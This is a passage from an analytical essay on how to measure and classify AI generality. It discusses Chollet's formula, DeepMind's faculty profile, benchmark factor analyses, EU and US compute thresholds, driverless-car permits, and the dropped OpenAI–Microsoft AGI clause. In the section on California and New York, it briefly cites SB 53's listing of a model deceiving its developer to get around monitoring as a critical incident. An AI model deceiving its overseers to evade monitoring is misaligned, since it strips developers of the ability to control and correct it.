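The choice of word still matters because people act on it. A manager who reads that AGI has arrived may conclude that a model can run a department without supervision. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's argument doesn't support that conclusion, and they wrote that models which passed law and medical exams weren't fully qualified to be lawyers or doctors. If AGI means AI that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks, including new kinds of work, it isn't here yet, mainly because nobody has shown a model learning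 a job by doing it.

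## What evidence would settle the classification?

Models may be unable to learn a job by doing it, or nobody may have run the right test. Waymo's crash record doesn't show how its cars handle unforeseen situations. To answer both questions, testers would have to measure the three requirements for applied broad intelligence (a wide field, success in unforeseen situations, and no human intervention). Success in unforeseen situations is the hardest to measure, because whether a situation is unforeseen depends on what the developers had already put into the system.

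### Chollet's formula

Chollet wrote a formula that takes this into account. In words, a system's intelligence is the skill it gains, weighted by how hard it is to generalize from the training to the test, and divided by the relevant knowledge it started with plus the relevant experience it received. This is averaged over all the tasks in a chosen scope. In symbols:

*I* = average over tasks of [ *ω* × *θ* × Σ *p*(*C*) × *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ]

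- *ω* is the value that whoever is doing the measuring places on the task.
- *θ* is the skill the system reaches.
- *C* is a curriculum, meaning the sequence of situations and feedback the system trains on, and *p*(*C*) is its probability. The sum includes only the curricula that bring the system to skill *θ*, so a system that gets there only some of the time scores lower.
- *P* stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system contains before training, including whatever its developers built in.
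- *E* is experience, the relevant new information the system receives during training, again as a share of the solution. Repetition and irrelevant data don't count.
- *GD* is generalization difficulty, the share of the solution that is missing both from the system's starting state and from the simplest program that handles the training situations perfectly.

Suppose two systems learn to process invoices at a company with unusual rules. Engineers built half of the solution into system A, and worked examples supplied most of the rest. System B started with very little and saw fewer examples. If there is one task with a value of 1, and each system always receives the same training, the formula gives:

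| System | Skill (out of 100) | Priors | Experience | Difficulty | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 90 × 0.1 / 0.9 = 10 |
| B | 70 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 70 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 105 |

System A is better at the job, but system B is about ten times as intelligent by this measure. A company with a backlog of invoices should choose A, but B may be the better choice if the company expects to rewrite its rules every few months.

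Nobody could measure the numbers in this example. Chollet measures shares of a solution by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, points out that no method can calculate this length in general, or even approximate it to within a fixed margin. The result also depends on the programming language. If the missing part of a solution takes 1 unit of code out of 100, the difficulty is 1%. In a language that makes both programs a million units longer, it is 1,000,001 out of 1,000,100, or almost 100%. Gurevich therefore treats the mathematics as motivation rather than a usable measure.

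The formula is still a useful guide to what a fair test has to control. For instance, only relevant priors count, so having read most of the internet counts against a model only to the extent that the internet contains the solution. In Chollet's rules for comparing two systems, both should be able to learn the same tasks, start with similar knowledge, and face tasks that neither they nor their developers have seen. The tester sets a pass mark that both can reach, and the more intelligent system is the one that needs less experience to reach it. In the invoice example, the mark could be 70, and the tester would count how many worked examples A needed to reach it.

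### Ten faculties and no total

A more practical proposal for measuring progress towards general AI came from Google DeepMind in March 2026. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Their protocol has three stages:

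1. Testers give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks stay private so that nobody can train on them, outsiders check both the tasks and the results, and the formats and difficulty vary.
2. A large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (a high-school degree in the United States) does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools.
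3. For each faculty, the testers work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms. They publish all ten percentages as a profile, with the uncertainty in each, instead of a single score.

A profile reports each ability separately, so a good average can't hide a missing one. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that falls below the human median on even one of the ten faculties to struggle with at least some real work, and a system above the median on all ten to do well in many real situations.

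That standard is stricter than it seems. Half of the sample falls below the median on any given faculty, so at least half, and probably many more, fall below it on at least one of the ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all of them. Most adults would therefore show what the protocol calls a significant weakness. A fairer test would compare a system's weakest faculties with a typical person's weakest ones.

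The protocol also depends on tests that didn't exist when its designers proposed it. They found large gaps in the tests for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition, and Google offered outside researchers $200,000 in prizes to help fill them. Their list of abilities includes prospective memory, which is remembering to do something at the right time. A good test of prospective memory might have predicted that Luna, the agent running the San Francisco shop, would fail to schedule any staff for opening day.

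A profile of this kind would help to decide whether a tool-using model is general, but it would reveal little about a self-driving car. Burnell and colleagues use a self-driving car to show why speed matters, since spotting a hazard too late is useless, but they measure speed separately from the ten faculties. They also say that testing faculties can't replace testing a system in the work it is meant to do, and that researchers still have to establish how a weakness in one faculty affects that work.

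### Can a few tests stand in for the rest?

If AI scores shared a strong general factor, like *g* in people, a model's results in mathematics would be good evidence about its office work, and testing everything would be unnecessary. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for such a factor in the published scores of 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the scores were missing, so his main analysis uses the 19 models with results on all five core tests, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

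He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for as much of the difference between models as possible. The table shows how much that combination explains.

| Group | Share explained by one factor |
|---|---|
| People, on typical sets of mental tests | 40–60% |
| All 19 models | 90% |
| All 19 models, after removing the trend over time | 77% |
| 7 models from March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% |
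| 7 models from April to September 2024 | 77% |

Part of the 90% reflects newer models being better at everything. To remove this effect, Krakauer estimated each model's expected score from its release date and analysed only the differences between actual and expected scores. The factor was weaker after this correction but still stronger than in people.

Krakauer attributes the drop from 92% to 77% to specialization, as companies began to build models for long reasoning, programming and tool use. That is plausible, but each figure comes from only seven models. He also suggests that a second factor emerged after September 2024, but says the four models behind this are too few to confirm it. When he subtracts the general factor, most of the remaining correlations between tests are negative, and he takes this as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But when five tests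 have nearly equal weight in a factor, as these do, subtracting it pushes the remaining correlations towards an average of about −0.25 even without a trade-off, which is close to his average of −0.24.

Other studies support a strong general factor but disagree about whether it is the only one. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that explained 65.6% of the differences in scores. Epoch AI, a research group, found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, so sharing a subject raises the correlation surprisingly little. However, the *ADELE technical blog* notes that a 2023 study by Burnell and others found three factors, and suggests that the results conflict because the tests may not cover all the relevant abilities. Epoch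 AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a weaker second dimension, of borderline significance, that separates models good at agent tasks from models good at vision and mathematics.

Even a perfect general factor wouldn't show that any one model is equally good at everything. Suppose three models score 30, 60 and 90 in mathematics, and 5, 10 and 15 in office work. The scores are perfectly correlated, so a single factor explains all the differences between the models, but the best model is still poor at office work. The factor can rank the models, but it can't show whether one that excels at mathematics can run a shop. Krakauer's core tests consist of short, self-contained problems with checkable answers, so they also can't show whether the factor extends to work that takes weeks.

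A test designed for people may also measure something different in a machine. In one experiment in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, people and models had to find tokens hidden in boxes without opening the same box unnecessarily. The 11 human participants lost marks mainly because they forgot where they had looked, and their average score rose from 0.90 to 0.98 out of 1 when they could see a record of their moves. The models had this record throughout, but several had trouble using it and scored close to zero on the hard version with pictures.

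### Results that would separate the verdicts

Direct tests of the disputed abilities would be more informative than more exams. The most useful tests would hold whole fields out of development, so that the developers don't know which kind of work the testers will choose. For a self-driving car, an outside group could pick a city after the software was final and start the car there without a map. Passing would show that the car's ability isn't tied to prepared places. A car that failed could still have applied broad intelligence on mapped streets, which the testers could check by setting up road closures, obstructions and police signals on a closed track, in arrangements the developers hadn't seen.

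Holding out a field from a language model is harder because the internet covers nearly every existing occupation, so testers could invent a field. They might create a customs system for a fictional country, with its own laws, forms, software and past rulings, keep all of it off the internet, and have the model run the customs office for three months. Some tasks would resemble real customs work, but people also bring relevant experience to a new job. The fair comparison is with capable adults who have never worked in customs and have the same tools.

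Classifying either kind of system also requires a full count of human interventions. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes scoring tasks under a fixed budget that can include such interventions. The count should distinguish between help the system asked for, takeovers it didn't ask for, repairs to finished work, and changes made by developers, because these have different implications for the third requirement. It should include the same figures for people, since new employees need correcting too.

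Showing that a system rarely needs intervention takes many jobs. If it finishes *n* jobs in a row without an intervention, testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. They would need about 3,000 clean jobs to show a rate below one in a thousand. Waymo's cars make that many trips in about an hour, so the company could settle how often they need help by publishing its logs. But 3,000 month-long jobs would take 250 years of work. Many copies of a model could do them in parallel, but people would still have to check the results.

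A third measurement is how efficiently a system becomes competent. Following Chollet's rules, testers would set the standard of a competent newcomer and record how much practice the system needs to reach it without updates from its developers. If engineers retrain it, their work counts too. Chollet also mentions computing power, energy, time and risk. Risk matters especially for cars, because a system that has to make mistakes on public roads to learn endangers other people. Money is less informative about generality. ARC Prize reports that the best entry in its 2025 competition cost $0.20 per task, which helps in judging how practical the method is, but a cheaper system isn't necessarily more general.

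Finally, testers should measure performance outside the field that the developers claim for the system. Carmakers already state this field, which is called the operational design domain. Developers of language models usually don't, so the models' defenders can dismiss any failure as outside the intended use while counting every success. A developer that claimed applied broad intelligence in, say, office administration would have to define that field before the test. Failures outside it wouldn't count against the claim, although a system that recognizes when it is outside that field and stops is much safer than one that continues.

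The table gives the verdict that each result would support.

| Result | Driving system | Tool-using model |
|---|---|---|
| Handles invented situations inside its field about as well as people do, with few interventions | Applied broad intelligence on mapped streets | Applied broad intelligence in that field |
| Does well on familiar situations but badly on invented ones | A good driver within a fixed set of situations, closer to narrow AI | Skill that comes mostly from training data |
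| Often needs people to step in unasked | Not applied broad intelligence, even with a low crash rate | Not applied broad intelligence, even if its best work is excellent |
| Becomes competent in a held-out place or field only after its developers retrain it | A separate extension for each new place | Applied broad intelligence in a growing list of fields, but not general AI |
| Becomes competent in a held-out place or field through its own practice | Close to Chollet's Level 5 car, but still limited to driving | Strong evidence of general AI, especially if it happens in several unrelated fields |
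| Learns useful work outside its stated field | The first sign of generality beyond driving | Further evidence of general AI |

For cars, tests in invented situations would be the most informative, because Waymo's crash record already covers familiar ones. For tool-using models, the most informative test would be in a held-out field with a record of practice, because every published definition they clearly fail to meet involves long work, learning or both.

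Results will be mixed, so testers also need a rule for combining them. Chojecki would score each family of tasks by the worst result in it. That rule is too strict for general AI, but it makes sense where a single kind of failure can kill someone. A car that handles 49 kinds of road closure but drives into the fiftieth would still have a high average score.

### What evidence can't decide

Even if testers ran all of this and published the results, people could still disagree about whether a system was AGI. Aguilera Briones argues that we shouldn't expect more evidence to end the dispute, because the definitions differ in what they count as an achievement, and that choice depends on values. The argument draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of essentially contested concepts, which are terms that both describe and judge something, so competent people keep disagreeing about how to apply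 them.

Aguilera Briones built a framework called DAF-AGI, which sorts definitions of AGI into five families based on what they use as the standard: performance on tasks, replacement of paid work, a place on a scale of levels, a profile of human abilities, or efficiency in learning. A sixth position rejects any threshold. The framework rates a leading example of each family on five criteria, such as whether it can be tested and whether it specifies which people to compare the system with. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict and who has the authority to announce it.

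Aguilera Briones then tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the performance family supported it. The claim couldn't be judged under the economic family without evidence that AI had replaced workers on a large scale. The other three families didn't support the claim, and the sixth position left the question unanswered.

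Some of this result follows from how Aguilera Briones set up the test. The claim is about outperforming people on tasks, so it naturally satisfies a definition based on that. Nobody in particular had made the claim in that form, and Aguilera Briones wrote both it and the performance definition by combining common arguments. Aguilera Briones also chose the definitions, devised the criteria and gave all the ratings alone. The paper acknowledges this and includes the scoring rules so that others can repeat the exercise, but until several people do so independently, the ratings are one researcher's judgement. The finding that the families lead to different verdicts is more secure, because it depends mostly on published results and on what the definitions require.

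The evidence has also changed, as leading models have far surpassed the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 scores behind the learning-efficiency family's verdict. Repeating the exercise might now show that two families support the claim. This suggests that evidence can settle more than the argument implies. AlphaGo fails all five definitions, so nobody disputes that it is narrow. If a future system satisfied all five, few people would care which one was right. The choice of definition matters most for systems that satisfy some definitions but not others, as tool-using models do now.

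Aguilera Briones is right that in such cases somebody has to choose a definition before evidence can settle the classification. The best definition depends on its purpose. One meant to warn of danger should allow an early verdict and accept some false alarms, while one meant to settle a formal claim shouldn't. Two organizations could therefore reasonably classify the same system differently.

Applied broad intelligence leaves less room for this kind of disagreement because its definition specifies what to measure. But it doesn't specify how wide a field has to be, how many interventions are too many or which people to use for comparison. One intervention in a thousand jobs might be fine for expense reports and unacceptable for a car carrying passengers. No test can determine the right limit, but testers can publish their limit before they see any results, so that neither developers nor critics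 can change it afterwards.

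## Which laws and contracts depend on how general a system is?

The European Union, California and New York impose duties on developers whose models are general enough. Researchers have not agreed on a test for generality, and the three laws rely on signs that are easier to check, mainly the amount of computation used to train a model. Until April 2026, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft also depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, a term that none of the three laws uses. Vehicle regulators approve a car's software for particular roads and conditions, without asking how general it is.

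### What "general-purpose" means in the EU

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of products by other companies. The definition covers the model but not the system around it. Recital 97, one of the Act's explanatory notes, gives legal certainty as the reason for separating the two.

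This definition depends only on how many kinds of task a model can do competently, so it sets a much lower bar than any definition of AGI. The model doesn't have to match people at anything, and nobody has to check how it copes with situations its makers didn't foresee.

Even that is hard to check, because no regulator could list every task. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore use a two-part indicator. Training must have taken more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic calculations a computer performs), and the model must be able to generate language, or to generate images or video from text.

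The Commission chose 10^23 floating-point operations because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so a single figure reflects both. The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for generality. The output test is based on the view that language gives a model a wider range of abilities than any other kind of output, since a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

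The guidelines apply the indicator to several imaginary models:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Meets the indicator? | General-purpose model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with broad training data | 10^24 | Yes | Probably |
| Small language model with few abilities | 10^22 | No | No |
| Speech transcription | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Songs from written prompts | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Chess or video games | 10^24 | No | No |
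| Weather modelling | 10^24 | No | No |

The transcription model passes both parts of the indicator, because it generates text, but it can do only one kind of work. In such cases the definition overrides the indicator. A model below 10^23 FLOP is likewise still general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

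### The presumption of systemic risk

The EU AI Act places heavier duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that they do if training took more than 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of ordinary general-purpose models must document them, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with systemic risk must also run safety evaluations, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

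A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which may be before training ends. The developer can argue that the model doesn't belong in the class, but it has the burden of proof. Poor benchmark results can support its case, but safety measures can't, because the Commission treats them as managing the risk rather than showing that it is absent. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. The Commission can also put a model in the class that never reached the threshold.

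Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or have them withdraw a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set concerned the safety and security of models and another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data.

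The weak point is the figure of 10^25. OpenAI used more than 100,000 Nvidia chips to train GPT-6 Astra. Suppose a cluster of 100,000 chips performs 10^15 useful operations per chip per second, which is a reasonable round figure for recent hardware. It would then perform 10^20 operations a second and reach the legal lines in these times:

| Legal line | FLOP | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10^23 | 17 minutes |
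| EU, presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 | 28 hours |
| California and New York, frontier model | 10^26 | 12 days |

Real chips may be a few times faster or slower, but a threshold that a leading company can reach in a couple of days no longer identifies the most advanced models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to use its power to update the threshold, but it hadn't committed to doing so.

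The Act can still work with an outdated threshold. Membership in the legal class depends on how a model compares with the best current models, so the standard rises as they improve, but the threshold for presuming membership stays fixed. More and more ordinary models will therefore be presumed to belong to the class, and their developers will have to argue case by case that they don't.

### Two models under the EU rules

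Suppose a company sells a late-2026 frontier model with a web browser and a program that runs code. The model writes text, and the company trained it on a broad range of material with well over 10^25 FLOP, so it is a general-purpose model and the Act presumes systemic risk. If the model fails more than half of the ordinary office processes in AutomationBench, that is a good argument against calling it AGI, but it doesn't change the model's status under the Act, which compares it with other models and not with office workers.

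Adding a browser to a model may greatly change what it can do, but it doesn't change the FLOP count of its training, so a threshold based on training compute doesn't reflect the difference. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's settings than with the standard harness, although its training compute was the same.

Under other parts of the AI Act, a model's tools can affect which rules apply. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents have no category of their own. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and also counts as an AI system, so the rules for models and for systems both apply. The model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when the Commission considers designating it as a systemic risk. A modest model with excellent tools could therefore end up in the stricter class, but only if the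 Commission noticed and acted.

Now take a model that a robotaxi company has trained only to drive, using 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Its input is sensor data and its output is a path for the car. The guidelines don't include a driving example, but the chess model is a close parallel:

1. The training compute is 500 times the line for general-purpose models.
2. The model can't generate language, and it can't turn text into images or video, so it doesn't meet the indicator.
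3. The company then has to check whether the model is nevertheless versatile enough to count. It only drives, so it isn't.
4. The presumption of systemic risk applies only to general-purpose models. The model is therefore outside that class too, although its training compute is five times the figure.

Like Morris and colleagues' levels of AGI, the Act treats driving as a single kind of task. A car with applied broad intelligence therefore gets the same classification as a chess program, however well it handles a crowd at a fireworks show or a police officer's hand signals.

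If the company's driving model also explained its decisions in words, it would generate language and meet the indicator. It would probably still be exempt, like the transcription model, as long as it could talk competently only about driving. If the company instead trained another developer's language model further on driving data, the model might keep much of its versatility. The company would become responsible for a general-purpose model only if the extra training used more than a third of the original compute.

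A program that generates video of imaginary traffic from written descriptions, for simulation, would be a harder case. Text-to-video is on the Commission's list, and a company doesn't have to sell a model to be covered. Using it internally is enough if the process is essential to a service the company offers to others.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, from 2025, covers anyone who has trained a "frontier model" or started to train one. The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A foundation model must have broad training data, be "designed for generality of output" and be adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same threshold and nearly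 the same definition, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* adds that both states count later training toward the threshold, so a developer can't stay below it by splitting training into stages.

Both states' laws therefore depend on breadth as well as compute. The 5 × 10^25 driving model is below their compute threshold, and one trained with ten times the compute would still be exempt because it was not designed for generality of output.

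These definitions depend on what a model was "designed for", while the EU's depends on what it can do. If a company set out to build a programming tool and ended up with a model that could also draft contracts and diagnose illnesses, the EU definition would cover it. In California, the company could argue that it hadn't designed the model for those other tasks. That argument would be weak if the training data was broad, since broad data is evidence of what the model was designed for, but the EU wording avoids the dispute.

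In California and New York, the heaviest duties also depend on company size, falling on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York originally defined large developers by compute and switched to revenue in 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Revenue indicates whether a developer can afford a compliance department, but not how general its model is. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and one of the most general models would have lighter duties than a large company with a weaker one.

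| | EU, general-purpose | EU, systemic risk | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line (FLOP) | 10^23, as an indicator | 10^25, as a presumption | 10^26, as part of the definition |
| Breadth | What the model can do | Must first be general-purpose | What the developer designed the model to do |
| Can a model below the line qualify? | Yes | Yes, if the Commission designates it | No |
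| Developer's revenue | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Above $500 million for the heaviest duties |

These legislators are also concerned with different dangers from those a car poses. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53, critical safety incidents include a loss of control over a frontier model that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, unless the developer was running a test designed to provoke this. A robotaxi that rolls past a police officer into a collision isn't on the list, because its software isn't a frontier model, and the vehicle regulator handles it instead.

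### Permission for certain roads

Rules for automated vehicles start from the field in which the system will work. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that such rules have typically graded vehicles by autonomy, using SAE's levels. The operational design domain then limits the conditions in which a vehicle may operate. A company that wants to run driverless cars for the public in California has to state this domain in its application to the Department of Motor Vehicles, and the permit covers only that domain. The EU's AI Act leaves cars largely to separate vehicle-approval laws, and its 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles also ties approval to the domain the manufacturer defines.

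A regulator can withdraw part of a self-driving car's permission to operate and leave the rest in place. After Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes in November 2026, California barred them from freeways but let them continue on city streets. Officials needed only evidence that the cars were unsafe on freeways. They didn't have to decide whether the cars were intelligent, or whether driving into closed lanes was an ordinary error or a failure to generalize.

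Examiners can also use a stated domain to plan tests, by listing its road types, speeds and weather and checking the car in each. But the list doesn't cover everything that can happen in the domain, as Waymo's trouble with closed lanes showed. Approving a car for a domain therefore limits where surprises can happen but doesn't show that the car can handle them.

Regulators can't simply apply this approach to a language model with a browser, because nobody could list the places where it might act. They could apply it to some systems that contain the same model. If the harness offers only two tools, one that looks up an order and one that issues refunds up to £50, an inspector can find the boundary of the system's field by reading the code. The model might still give a customer bad legal advice, but it couldn't file a lawsuit. In Stein's terms, a system can have something like an operational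 design domain only if all its tools are narrow.

### The contract that depended on AGI

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, with $1 billion, and its commitments later reached $13 billion. In return, it received exclusive rights to sell OpenAI's models and a share of revenue. According to Huxiu, OpenAI insisted that Microsoft's rights to any later technology would end if OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI. OpenAI's founding mission was that AGI should benefit all of humanity, so it let Microsoft profit from technology developed before AGI but held that no single company should own AGI.

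By Huxiu's account, the contract didn't define AGI clearly. The 2023 investment round added a measurable trigger based on how much profit OpenAI's systems could generate, reportedly around $100 billion. That figure was easy to check but didn't measure how general a system was. A narrow system might reach it by designing one extremely successful drug, while a system that could learn any job might not if competitors sold similar ones cheaply.

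The companies then changed the terms twice in six months:

| Version | Who decided that AGI had arrived | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| Original clause | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's rights to later technology |
| 2023 addition | Nobody, since a profit figure was the trigger | Microsoft's exclusive rights |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, subject to an independent expert panel | Revenue payments to Microsoft, and its access to confidential research methods |
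| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing |

The expert panel addressed a conflict of interest, since OpenAI stood to gain from its own announcement, but it didn't settle the definition of AGI. The panel's members would first have had to choose among the competing definitions, and Aguilera Briones points out that there is no formal procedure for doing so.

In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. Two months later they dropped both. Under the new terms, quoted by Willison (2026), Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison interprets those words as the end of the AGI clause. The Decoder's *OpenAI and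 Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that the clause is gone, and that both companies described the new terms as clearer and more predictable.

Huxiu reported that soon after the clause changed, three OpenAI executives gave different answers about whether the company had reached AGI, within about ten days around the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Sam Altman said the company wasn't quite at AGI but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said it was 80% of the way there. Greg Brockman spoke of an AGI era, which could have started a dispute over billions of dollars under the old clause. When a reporter asked him whether this was a formal declaration, he answered that the term was no longer tied to the agreement with Microsoft.

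This evidence doesn't explain why the companies dropped the clause. They were also negotiating exclusivity, cloud contracts and Microsoft's stake of about 27% in OpenAI, and Huxiu declines to infer a motive. But two companies with ample legal resources and full access to the models did choose fixed dates over terms that depended on a finding of AGI.

EU legislators made a similar choice in July 2026, when they postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems because technical standards were late. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that they set fixed dates rather than making the start depend on when the standards appeared.

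### Should any rule wait for AGI?

Some critics of the term AGI would keep it out of laws and contracts altogether because reaching AGI wouldn't be an event that anyone could act on. They contrast it with the first atomic bomb, whose explosion was unmistakable and affected the war almost immediately. A model that passes an agreed test looks much like the model before it. Companies then need years to reorganize their work around it, as they did with electricity, and an AI system's power depends on what people connect it to and let it do. On this view, we could call a system AGI only in retrospect, after its effects had appeared, which would be too late for the label to serve as a legal or contractual trigger.

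The history of the Microsoft clause supports the point about observability, since none of the things tried (a board, a profit figure and a panel) provided a trigger that both companies wanted to keep. The argument about slow effects is sound for most of the economy but weaker for dangerous abilities, which can matter on the day of release. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* describes how Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model to vetted partners because of its abilities in computer security. Those abilities seem to have come from the model's general skill with complex software, since a model that can understand and change a program can also find its flaws.

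There is a good reason for rules to take account of breadth even if they ignore AGI, because a broad model may have abilities that nobody aimed for. The developer of a chess program knows which abilities to test, but the developer of a broad model may not. Mondaq compares a high-risk system, which the AI Act classifies by its intended use, to a supersonic aircraft, and a general-purpose model with systemic risk to a powerful jet engine that other companies could fit to civilian or military aircraft. Regulators who examine only finished systems will find the underlying model's dangers late, and will have to find them again in each system that uses it.

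Breadth also affects who should write the rules. A driving system needs only one regulator, which must understand roads. A model that drafts contracts, advises patients and runs code would need the regulators of law, medicine and software to coordinate, and some of its work would fall outside the remit of all three. Cross-sector rules therefore make sense for such a model, though they add little for a driving system.

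### Compute, capability or a jump in capability?

Compute is a crude measure of breadth, but a developer knows it before training starts, and it doesn't require an agreed benchmark. A capability test measures what matters more directly, but it comes later, and its result depends on the harness and the reasoning setting. If the result decided which duties applied, the developer would have a reason to ask for a weak setup. The EU starts with a presumption based on compute and allows a later argument about capabilities, which is a reasonable response to these problems if somebody keeps the compute threshold up to date.

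Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed rules that depend on how much a model improves on earlier ones. In September 2026 he called for the industry to slow down. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, reports that he wanted outside evaluators and an exemption from antitrust law so that companies could coordinate on safety, and comments that the EU had already put much of this into law a year earlier. In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing that the government be able to block risky training and that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

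The waiting period concerns only AI research, so nobody has to decide whether a model is AGI. A model could be dangerous in that field while failing to run a shop. This makes the proposal much easier to apply than the Microsoft clause. But "much stronger" is hard to define, because the size of a jump depends on the test. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 55 points on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, but by only seven on the partial score for long computer jobs in OSWorld 2.0. The rule would have to name its tests in advance, and they should measure research work, since that is the danger the waiting period is meant to address. Developers could also avoid a sudden jump by releasing many small improvements, so the rule would need to compare each release with a fixed reference model and not just the previous release.

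### The cost of a wrong category

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that applying identical standards to very different agents creates "either unnecessary barriers or dangerous oversight gaps". They are writing about autonomy, but applying identical standards to systems that differ in generality could cause the same two problems.

Suppose a company sells an agent for ordering a shop's stock, built on a general model with access to email and a browser. A regulator that classifies the agent by this use will treat it as a minor business tool. Then the shop's owner asks it to sort job applications, and later to plan shifts and recommend dismissals, as Luna did in San Francisco. Recruitment and workforce management are high-risk uses in the EU, with strict requirements from December 2, 2027. The owner may not realize that these new requests have moved the unchanged software into another legal category.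 The company tested the agent on stock orders, so nobody has checked whether it treats applicants fairly. If thousands of shops use the same model, they will all have the same untested weakness.

The opposite error would occur if a law classified systems by compute alone. The driving model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would need the same evaluations as a frontier language model, including attempts to make it behave dangerously in ways that its output doesn't allow. These evaluations would cost money and find nothing. They might also reassure officials without showing how the car responds to a hand signal.

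Delaying self-driving cars can also lead to more injuries. By Waymo's figures, its cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers in the same areas. If an unsuitable rule stopped the fleet for six months and people drove the roughly 100 million miles it would have covered, there would be about 310 more injury crashes. The true number could be much lower, since the IIHS researchers found a smaller advantage for Waymo, but it would still be above zero.

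The two errors also differ in who is likely to report them. A company whose system is wrongly put under the rules for broader systems knows its product and has good reason to object, and the EU gives it a procedure for doing so. A company whose broad system is wrongly treated as narrow benefits from saying nothing, so the regulator has to discover the mistake alone, perhaps after an accident. This favours putting doubtful cases under the rules for general models and letting developers contest the classification.

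Vehicle law suggests that a developer seeking the lighter treatment could state the field in which its system works and show that the harness keeps it there. The refund system, with its two narrow tools, could qualify easily. The stock-ordering agent could qualify if its developer removed the browser and limited its email to suppliers. The model inside either system would still be general-purpose, because anyone who obtained it could put it in a different harness, and whoever trained it would still have separate duties.
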